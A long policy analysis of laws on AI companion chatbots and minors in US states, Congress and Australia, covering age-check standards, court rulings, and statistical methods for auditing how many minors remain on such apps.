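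Twelve American states had passed companion laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety in August and warned that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without doing much for children.

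Ten of the 12 laws give minors extra protection, such as limits on sexual content, on rewards for longer use and on discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Most apply these rules when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

"Actual knowledge" and "reason to know" standards can lead to different results. Suppose a user registers as 19, then mentions her eighth-grade teacher and asks the companion to help her hide her phone from her parents. The company can argue that it lacked actual knowledge because it had only her stated age, while a regulator can argue that the conversation gave it reason to know she was a minor. Applying the reason-to-know standard therefore requires someone to decide how closely a company must read its users' chats.

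These laws are appealing because adults don't have to prove their age. Their weakness is that a company that looks for minors takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by looking less carefully. OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour, so it will often have reason to know that a user is a minor. There is much less evidence of this against a company that relies on users to enter their birth date, as the four companion services in eSafety's 2025 inquiry roughly did.

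Connecticut instead bars companies from offering minors an AI companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions, and its list of harms is longer than those in other states. Companies therefore have to assess their chatbots before a harmful conversation occurs.

All 12 laws also require companies, whatever the user's age, to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. These rules protect even a 15-year-old who has lied about her age, which a knowledge standard can't guarantee.

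### California's SB 1119

California's SB 243 took a knowledge-based approach. From 1 January 2026, it required companies that knew a user was a minor to disclose that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, repeals and replaces those provisions.

The new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies choose between determining each user's age and applying most of the protections for children to everyone. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though most of the protections for children start on 1 July.

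Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies get an app user's age range from the phone. A separate state law requires operating systems to collect the user's age at account setup and pass apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app developer that receives this signal is legally considered to know the user's age range.

A website has no such signal, so the company must have "reasonably determined" that the user isn't a minor, a standard borrowed from California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft regulations would let companies use facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

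A false birth date that a 15-year-old types into a companion's website doesn't satisfy the law, but the same date typed into a new phone last year may. This is because the operating system has to ask for an age but doesn't have to check it. A developer with clear and convincing evidence of a different age is supposed to rely on that evidence instead, so the behavioural models that ChatGPT and Character.AI use still matter. But a small company without such a model can accept the age the phone provides.

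Companies that admit children take on many duties from July. By default, a child's companion can't carry memories from one conversation into the next, send push notifications, or chat for more than an hour at a time or two hours a day. Companions for 16- and 17-year-olds can keep some memories if the company has effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

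A company that excludes children avoids nearly all of this. It only has to determine ages and publish a description of how it does so. Exclusion is therefore cheaper for a small company. The duty to determine ages has no exemption based on size, so it would also apply to Nomi, which has a staff of seven. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* reports that industry groups objected to the cost. A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce called the bill overly prescriptive, and another group said it would burden startups disproportionately.

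The exclusion route has a gap that matters more for children. Suppose an adults-only app runs a reasonable check and passes a 16-year-old as an adult. The rules on romance and emotional reliance apply only to companies that allow children, so she gets the adult product without those protections. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. But the right of children and parents to sue covers failures in the safeguards for child users, not in the age check.

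### Treating every user as a minor

California's second option, treating all users as minors, has precedents. COPPA requires websites aimed mainly at young children to treat all visitors as children, and Britain's Children's Code lets services choose to do the same. With this option, adults face no age check, and minors can't get around the rules by passing as adults.

Giving every user the child settings suits a homework helper or a general assistant much better than a companion. A Californian company that did this would have to give a 40-year-old one-hour sessions, a two-hour daily limit and a chatbot without memory. It couldn't change those settings unless it actually knew that the user wasn't a child, so adults who wanted fewer restrictions would still need an age check. The company would also have to remove romance for everyone, which would come close to eliminating Replika or Character.AI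 as products.

A chatbot that retains nothing between sessions might not need the option, because California defines a companion partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across conversations. Eichen and Leong think recall of past interactions is part of what brings a general chatbot under the law.

American lawmakers would also struggle to require this treatment. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept adults from buying books unsuitable for children, because it limited adults to reading only what was fit for children. California avoids a direct conflict with that ruling by leaving the choice to the company.

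### Colorado, Georgia and New York

Colorado and Georgia go beyond the knowledge standard by requiring companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate ages, as Tobey and colleagues describe. Colorado's duty covers publicly available conversational AI services in general, not just companion apps. Georgia's applies only where proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. A Georgia company whose companion offers friendship but can't produce sexual material may therefore have no duty to estimate users' ages.

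Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado's and California's requirements, which would make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companies from providing a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" to under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a chatbot talking to a minor can't simulate companionship, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter, or ask unprompted emotional questions. It also can't use personal or health information that the minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

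Together, these features more or less make a chatbot a companion. A 14-year-old in New York can still use a chatbot, but one that complies with the law won't offer much companionship.

The text published by the New York State Senate makes it unlawful to provide the unsafe features unless certain conditions hold, one of which is that the company has already used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a "covered minor". The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows is a minor, but a company that never checked can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, complained that the actual-knowledge standard and the age-check requirement conflict and amount to checking everybody. The memo is right about checking everybody, at least for companies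 that keep the features. A company that removes them for all users wouldn't need to check ages.

Until the state issues detailed rules, companies can rely on a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. This is sensible because adults have little reason to pretend to be 15. Companies must also offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the age data after the check (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

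Tech:NYC, which represents the industry in New York, says that the law's vague language could cut children off from tutoring, homework help and coding assistants (AFP, *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children*, 2026). The law exempts customer service, research and employee productivity, but a maths tutor telling a discouraged 12-year-old that she is doing brilliantly might well count as flattery.

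### Australia's codes

In Australia, whether an AI companion needs age checks depends on what it can produce. The country's industry codes on age-restricted material, which the regulator eSafety registered in 2025, have mostly been in force since 9 March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from pornography and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A companion capable of sexually explicit conversation therefore needs an age check, while one that can't produce restricted material may not. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

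The timing suggests that the codes changed the companies' behaviour. Chai had finished switching to paid-only chats by the day before the deadline, and Character.AI's Australian age checks also date from early 2026. But both companies were also responding to eSafety's legal notices, so the codes may not be the only cause.

Australia's and Georgia's approaches are both limited to sexual content, the harm with the firmest evidence. They leave out a slower harm, in which a lonely teenager comes to confide only in a companion, and this can happen even if the companion never says anything explicit.

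### Two bills: the GUARD Act and Kentucky's HB 227

The strictest American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which would ban minors from AI companions. Twenty senators from both parties introduced it. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. New users would have to pass an age check before starting, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. Accepted methods include ID, bank records, and phone or app store accounts whose age came from a verified document, so neither California's unverified phone signal nor a typed birth date would be enough.

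The Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before reporting it on 11 May 2026. The original version required age verification for all general chatbots, but the new one requires it only for AI companions. The maximum civil penalty rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

Much would depend on the definition of a companion, which includes a chatbot that responds to a user's emotional disclosures in a way that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A general assistant could meet that definition when a teenager tells it about a break-up.

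The bill has not become law. The House passed its own package of children's online safety bills in June, but Senate differences left its future unclear (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). In August, a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

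Kentucky's HB 227, introduced in January 2026, came closest to combining a numerical threshold with individual checks. The bill, the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to addictive online platforms* (2026), would have covered companion platforms whose owners had more than 10 million registered users worldwide. Because that count includes both adults and children, the bill would have exempted a company with 9 million users even if all of them were 14.

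Above that size, the company would have had to estimate the age of each account holder from data it already held:

1. Within 14 days of the user's 25th hour on the platform in a six-month period, it makes a first estimate. Unless it is 80% confident that the user is over 16, it treats the user as a child, who needs a parent's consent to keep the account.
2. After 50 hours it revises the estimate, and now needs 90% confidence.
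3. It updates the estimate at least every 100 hours after that.

This approach protects occasional users' privacy and requires greater confidence as exposure rises, but it is slow. At Character.AI's average of 80 minutes a day, a user would reach 25 hours in about 19 days, and the company would have another two weeks to respond. A child could use a companion for a month before the company first estimates their age. HB 227 evidently didn't become law in this form, because Kentucky isn't among the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues counted in September.

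### What the courts allow

The main U.S. ruling on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025. It upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. This threshold is based on a site's content rather than its audience.

The outcome depended on how sceptically judges should examine such a law. Under strict scrutiny, a state has to show that it chose the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim, and most laws fail. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important aim and a law that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so a state may require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny because adults do have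 a right to see it.

*Paxton* supports age checks for sexual role-play well, so Georgia's narrow duty looks like the legally safest of the state laws. *Paxton* supports New York's ban on simulated friendship much less, because a chatbot that tells a 16-year-old "I missed you" isn't producing anything obscene. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because minors have speech rights too, and a state can't invent new categories of speech to keep from them.

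Lower courts are divided on how far *Paxton* reaches. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld Ohio's law restricting minors on social media. *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the court fell for a moral panic about social media, and that age verification is spreading beyond pornography, as Techdirt had warned. The same month, a federal judge blocked the age verification and parental consent provisions of Nebraska's social media law, finding that they likely violate the rights of users and companies, but left in place a requirement for a parents' dashboard (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).

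Companion companies also have to establish first that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case over the 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. The case settled in January 2026, leaving the question open. If the output isn't speech, a state could regulate companions much as it regulates toys, though adults could still object to the effect of age checks on their own speech and privacy.

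States can act without a companion law by using general consumer protection laws, which have neither an audience test nor an age check. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

No legal challenge to a companion law appears to have been filed by the end of November 2026, but two related cases could affect these laws. New York's chatbot bill, in the version the Business Council analysed, took its approved age-check methods from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on addictive social media feeds. NetChoice has now sued to block that act on First Amendment grounds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). If NetChoice wins, New York may have to find another basis for its list of methods.

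California's SB 1119 similarly depends on the state's 2024 social media law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court said it was too early to rule on that law's age-assurance rules because they wouldn't apply until 2027. That reason for waiting ends on 1 January 2027, when the companion laws in both states take effect.

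## How would each approach be audited?

An auditor of alcohol adverts can compare a brewer's ad purchases with audience figures that another company collected. No such outside figures exist for AI companions, so an audience threshold would rest largely on each company's own count of its users. Outsiders can test individual checks more easily, but most available tests examine the check itself and don't count the minors who remain on the app. To estimate how many remain, an auditor has to randomly sample people who passed the check and find out how many are under 18.

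### Audits of adverts

The outside figures come mostly from household panels run by measurement companies such as Nielsen. Broadcasters and advertisers rely on the same numbers, so neither side can easily manipulate them.

The half-yearly audits under the DISCUS code cover only a random portion of a distiller's past placements. Each sampled placement has to meet the threshold on data from the quarter in which it ran, or on later data. When the FTC reported in 2014, brewers audited every medium twice a year, while distillers audited print and digital adverts only once a year.

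Companies run these audits themselves, and outsiders mainly get involved by filing complaints. The distillers' board accepts complaints from consumers and competitors, keeps the complainant's identity secret and publishes its decisions. In 2014 the brewers' board consisted of three people from outside the industry, but the brewer had the first chance to settle each complaint, and competitors couldn't complain. The FTC urged the brewers to accept complaints from competitors, which was sensible because few people watch a company's adverts as closely as its rivals do.

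Compulsory orders give regulators the most detail. For the FTC's 2014 report, each company had to list every advert it ran in six months, with the brand, medium, date, time, programme, source of the audience figures, and number of people in the audience above and below 21. FTC staff then picked out brands whose compliance in a particular medium fell below 90% and asked the companies why. But the law barred the FTC from publishing any named company's placement data, and the agency had produced only four such reports in 15 years.

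### Why a companion's audience figure would come from the company

A panel could record that a phone opened a companion app, but measuring the app's audience this way would be difficult. In eSafety's survey, 0.3% of Australian children had used Nomi, so a panel of 10,000 children would contain about 30 Nomi users. Parents who agree to have a child's phone monitored are also unlikely to have a child who is hiding an app. Recording the chats as well would be very hard to justify.

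A regulator can still compel the companies to report. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to seven chatbot companies. Its *Order to File a Special Report* demanded monthly figures by age group for registered users, active users, subscribers and minutes of use, and a yearly list of the 100 most popular characters in each age group. From the answers, a regulator could calculate minors' share of accounts, people or time, and see which characters attract mostly teenagers.

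A company official must swear that the answers are true. This deters lying, but the answers can still be wrong if users gave false birth dates. If a 15-year-old registered as 19, the company will honestly report her as a young adult. The order partly addresses this by also requiring the company's tests and audits of its age checks, and its reasons for rejecting other methods it considered.

The distillers' rules for magazines whose audiences nobody measures offer a better model for an audience threshold. An independent research firm draws every nth name from the full subscriber list, and the subscriber personally fills in the form. Any age brackets must have a break at 21, since an "18 to 24" bracket would hide how many readers are under 21. For a companion app, the firm would draw from accounts active in the past month and put the break at 18. Some teenagers would lie, but probably fewer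 than at sign-up, because their access wouldn't depend on the answer.

Regulators could check the result against a survey of the general population, such as eSafety's. If a company reported 40,000 users aged 10 to 17 and the survey implied 125,000, the company would need to explain the difference, as long as both counted the same thing. This comparison fails for small apps for the same reason that a panel does.

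Complaints would reveal less than they do in advertising, because anyone can see a billboard outside a school but usually only the user sees a chat. Even so, from July 2027 California will require companies that admit children to let third parties report safety incidents to them, and its attorney general must open a public complaints channel by the start of 2028.

### Laboratory tests and certificates

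In a laboratory test, the tester runs an age check on people whose ages are known and counts the mistakes. NIST's evaluation of facial age estimation is the best example. It compares products fairly, but it can't show how a chatbot company uses the product, including which users the company never scans.

Certification has the same limitation. Ma and colleagues describe two international standards that a company might cite. IEEE 2089.1 ranks methods on a single scale of assurance, starting with an age that the user states without proof. ISO/IEC 27566-1 separates the policymaker who sets the age requirement, the provider that produces a result, and the service that acts on it. Neither standard follows a single decision from start to finish. When a user uploads a passport to get into a companion app, the user holds the evidence, a checker such as Persona evaluates it, and the app decides how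 to act on the result. Certifying the checker would therefore not show that the app acts on the result correctly.

New York's final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, published in July 2026, are the most developed legal model for certifying age checks, though they apply to social media, not companions. An accredited outside body must test each method every year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a method may wrongly classify at most 1% of children aged 8 to 13 as adults, and at most 15% of 17-year-olds. Inside Privacy reports that the tests also cover inconclusive results, adults wrongly blocked, attempts to cheat, and data deletion and encryption.

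The main criticism in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* is that New York certifies methods one at a time, although services combine them. Suppose a behavioural model wrongly passes 15% of 17-year-olds, and the service sends the other 85% to a face scan that also wrongly passes 15%. If the two methods' errors are independent, the scan lets through another 12.75% of the original group. The service then admits nearly 28% of 17-year-olds, even though each method meets New York's limit.

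The institute also points out that New York limits how many minors are wrongly admitted but not how many adults are wrongly stopped, which gives companies a reason to prefer strict methods that shut adults out. It is sceptical of the requirement to detect 98% of attempts to cheat, because the figure depends on which tricks the laboratory tries. A system could score well in a test using printed photographs and still miss a teenager who asks an older cousin to sit in front of the camera. The certification reports don't have to be public either, so outside researchers can't find such gaps.

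NetChoice objects that the businesses praising New York's rules sell the services the rules require. This is a conflict of interest, as it is whenever a company pays its own auditor. The conflict is a better reason to publish the test results than to have no tests.

### Test accounts and what a platform already knows

An auditor can also open test accounts. They might give their age as 15 on one, and as 25 on another while chatting about homework and a school dance. The auditor records whether the service moves either account to a teen version, how long that takes and whether it asks for proof of age. Test accounts can reveal failures that laboratory tests can't, such as Chub AI's advice to Australian users to mask their location.

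Test accounts are weaker at measuring how often a check fails. If 20 test accounts all fail to get in, the true rate of wrongly admitted minors could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Adults playing teenagers may not write like them, and an adult's face can't test whether a scan would stop a 15-year-old. Using real teenagers would solve the problems with adult testers, but it means asking children to try to enter an adult service, which requires their parents' consent and a guarantee that they leave as soon as they succeed.

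A related test looks for signs that a platform already knows a user is a minor. In 2025, students at a law school in Washington, DC, tried this on Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI. They wanted to know when a company "willfully disregards" a user's age, the phrase in Colorado's privacy law that makes a company responsible even if it claims ignorance. They examined five kinds of evidence:

- **Stated age:** all three services asked for a birth date at sign-up.
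- **Network traffic:** the students modified iPhones so that they could read the data passing between each app and its servers. Before sign-up they found no sign of age. After it, fields such as the user's birth date kept appearing in later sessions, so the company had stored them.
- **Advertising:** Roblox let advertisers choose players' age ranges, and TikTok inferred ages partly from behaviour. Character.AI showed no adverts but reserved the right to target them.
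- **Restrictions:** all three gave declared minors a different service. Character.AI used a separate model for teenagers.
- **Writing:** the students trained software to guess from a message whether the writer was a minor. It was right 76% of the time for Character.AI.

The students considered the first two kinds of evidence highly certain and the last the least certain. The 76% figure deserves even less weight than they gave it. ChatGPT wrote all of the training and test messages, so the software learned to distinguish ChatGPT's portrayal of teenagers from its portrayal of adults. The Character.AI test used only about 135 messages, so its margin of error is about seven points.

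The traffic test is the most useful to a regulator because anyone with the right equipment can repeat it without the company's help, and it can disprove a claim that the company didn't know a user's age. But it finds only minors who gave their real age, because a 15-year-old who enters a 19-year-old's birth date appears in the traffic as 19.

### Logs, appeals and California's audits

With the company's cooperation, an auditor can read its logs, which record how many users each method assessed, how many passed, failed or got an inconclusive result, and how many users were never asked for proof. An auditor with that last number would have found the main weakness in Australia's social media checks much sooner than a survey of children did.

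Appeals give a rough measure of how many adults a service wrongly stops. Suppose it marks 1,000 users as minors, 200 appeal and 180 prove that they are adults. Then at least 18% of the marks were wrong. The real share is probably higher, because some adults will give up or refuse to show ID. Neither logs nor appeals show how many minors got in, because the service recorded them as adults and they have no reason to appeal.

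California will require outside audits of companion companies that admit children. Under SB 1119, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, a company must have its first audit by the start of 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary documents, but the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause, while the public gets a shorter summary.

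On Eichen and Leong's reading, the law's audits don't apply to companies that exclude minors. These companies depend most on their age checks, but no auditor has to examine whether the checks work. Character.AI, which bans under-18s from open-ended chat, would probably be exempt for this reason alone. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are also exempt until 2032. Where an audit does happen, it covers policies, controls and practices, so a company could pass with a well-documented check that admits many children.

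### Counting the minors who remain

A combined audit applies the statistical method of an audience threshold after the individual check. The auditor draws a random sample from everyone the service treats as an adult, including people it never asked for proof, and determines their ages by a stronger method than the service used.

If a random sample of 300 users contains no minors, the true share of minors is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the share were exactly 1%, the chance that all 300 were adults would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it would be even lower if the share were higher. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the sample size, so showing that the share is below 0.1% takes a sample of 3,000 with no minors.

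The result is less precise if the sample includes minors. If three of 300 users are minors, the estimated share is 1%, but the true share could be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

The sample should come from accounts active in the past month, for the same reason that a threshold shouldn't count abandoned accounts. The audit should also reach people while they are chatting, because an email would go to the adult who verified the account, even if a younger sister now uses it.

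### When minors refuse

The calculation assumes that everyone in the sample answers, and minors have the most reason not to. Suppose minors' true share is 3%, and 80% of adults but only 10% of minors take part. Minors will then make up 0.4% of respondents. An auditor who collects 300 answers has about a one in three chance of finding no minors and wrongly concluding that their share is below 1%.

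The cautious alternative is to count everyone who refuses as a possible minor. If 240 of 300 people prove that they are adults and 60 don't answer, the share of minors is between zero and 20%. That range is accurate but too wide to enforce a 1% limit. Many of those who refuse will be adults, judging by the British survey in which only 19% of people were willing to prove their age for a dating app.

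An auditor can narrow the range by following up with some of the people who refused. Suppose the auditor picks 30 of the 60 at random, offers them payment or a private way to prove their age, and learns how old all 30 are. If three are minors, about 10% of all the refusers are, which adds two percentage points to the overall share. The auditor needs proof only from people who say they are adults, since hardly any adult would claim to be 16 to an auditor.

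A regulator could instead let the service suspend anyone who doesn't respond. More adults would respond, but minors would learn that an invitation from the auditor puts their accounts at risk, and some would ask an adult to respond for them.

### Counting with an imperfect classifier

Software that estimates every user's age avoids refusals, because nobody has to answer. It makes mistakes in both directions, though, and the auditor has to correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of minors whom the software flags as minors. Specificity is the share of adults whom it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged users are a mixture of minors whom the software caught and adults whom it misjudged:

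flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6% of users as minors, the true share of minors is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%. In an app with 10,000 users, it flags 600, of whom about 106 are minors and 494 are adults. If the specificity is really 94%, the same calculation gives a share of zero, because mistakes about adults would account for every flag.

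The table shows how much a one-point error in specificity matters at two flagged shares, with sensitivity at 90%.

| Assumed specificity | True share if 6% flagged | True share if 22% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.3% | 20.9% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| 94% | 0% | 19.0% |

An auditor can therefore use a classifier to tell whether an app is near a 22.1% audience threshold, but not whether an age check has missed 1% or 2% of minors. The auditor would have to test the classifier on about 1,800 known adults to measure its specificity to within one percentage point, and on about 46,000 to measure it to within a fifth of a point. Those adults would also have to resemble the app's users, because a classifier that does well on 45-year-olds will wrongly flag many more of the 19-year-olds who use companions.

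The auditor also can't reuse the service's software. If a company removes everyone its model flags and the auditor then runs the same model, it will flag almost nobody, and the remaining minors will be the ones it missed. A different classifier can still help the auditor choose whom to check. In the 10,000-user example, about 18% of flagged users are minors, compared with roughly 0.1% of the rest, so an identity check on a flagged user is much more likely to find a minor.

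### A ceiling as a performance standard

Regulators have begun to set numerical limits on errors in age checks. In August 2026 a federal judge entered a consent judgment against Meta, part of an $18 billion settlement with US states over harm to young users. Ortutay (2026) reports that no category of Meta's child-safety commitments is more detailed than age assurance. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta must distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults with specified levels of accuracy within a year. ComplexDiscovery describes numerical limits on errors, an independent auditor and obligations that last a decade.

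Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who became a critic of its safety record, called the age section "reasonably good" and told PBS that Meta "should be measured on effectiveness, not effort". The same principle would favour going further for companions by limiting the share of minors who remain. The rule might require a company to show, with 95% confidence, that minors make up less than 1% of its monthly users. The company could choose its own method, and a regulator wouldn't need to decide whether a seven-year buffer is better than a passport check.

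A ceiling on minors' share of remaining users would demand more of the apps that teenagers want most. In the earlier example of two apps that use the same check, minors would be 0.8% of the large app's remaining users, just inside a 1% ceiling. They would be 3.4% of the small app's, so it would need a stricter check. But the large app would still have 144,000 minors, compared with 1,200 on the small one. A share ceiling alone therefore has the main flaw of the advertising rule on a smaller scale, and it needs a limit on the number of minors, or on minor reach, as well. It also needs a limit on wrongly refused adults, because otherwise the easiest way to comply would be to refuse anyone who looks under 30.

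The sample has to be large enough to be fair to the company. If the rule required a sample of 300 with no minors, an app whose true share of minors was 0.5%, half the ceiling, would fail more than three times in four. With a sample of 3,000, the auditor could allow up to 20 minors and still be confident that the share is below 1%, and the same app would pass more than nine times in ten. For the large app, 3,000 people is under 0.02% of users. A company the size of Nomi would find the cost much harder to bear, so the regulator might reasonably pay for small firms' samples.

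### Who should hold the data

In a sampling audit, a few people prove their age again so that the regulator doesn't have to trust a check on millions. The total loss of privacy is small, but it is real for the people chosen, particularly if the audit ties their identity to a companion account. The audit doesn't require reading their chats to guess their ages, which would be far worse for their privacy.

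No single organisation needs to see everything. The audit could run as follows:

1. The company fixes a list of the accounts active in the past month, with random codes in place of names, and sends it to the auditor.
2. The auditor picks accounts at random. The company can't choose them, and it can't tidy up the list afterwards.
3. The app shows each selected user a link to the auditor's own page. Adults prove their age there, ideally with a credential that reveals only that they are over 18.
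4. The auditor records "adult", "minor" or "no answer" against each code, publishes the totals and deletes the individual answers after the regulator has checked the procedure.

The company knows whom it invited but not what they answered, while the auditor sees the answers without the names or chats. The regulator sees the totals and can inspect the method. NetChoice complains that New York makes companies keep test results for ten years. Keeping totals and error rates that long is reasonable, but keeping copies of IDs would be reckless.

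The hardest decision is whether to tell the company when the auditor finds a 14-year-old. Telling the company would get the child off the app and, under many state laws, give the company the knowledge that triggers its duties. But if children expect to lose their accounts, they will stop answering, and the audit will undercount minors. Keeping the answers confidential is probably better for a sample of a few thousand, because an accurate count can force a company to fix a check that is failing many thousands of children. The auditor can still show sources of help on its page to every minor who responds.
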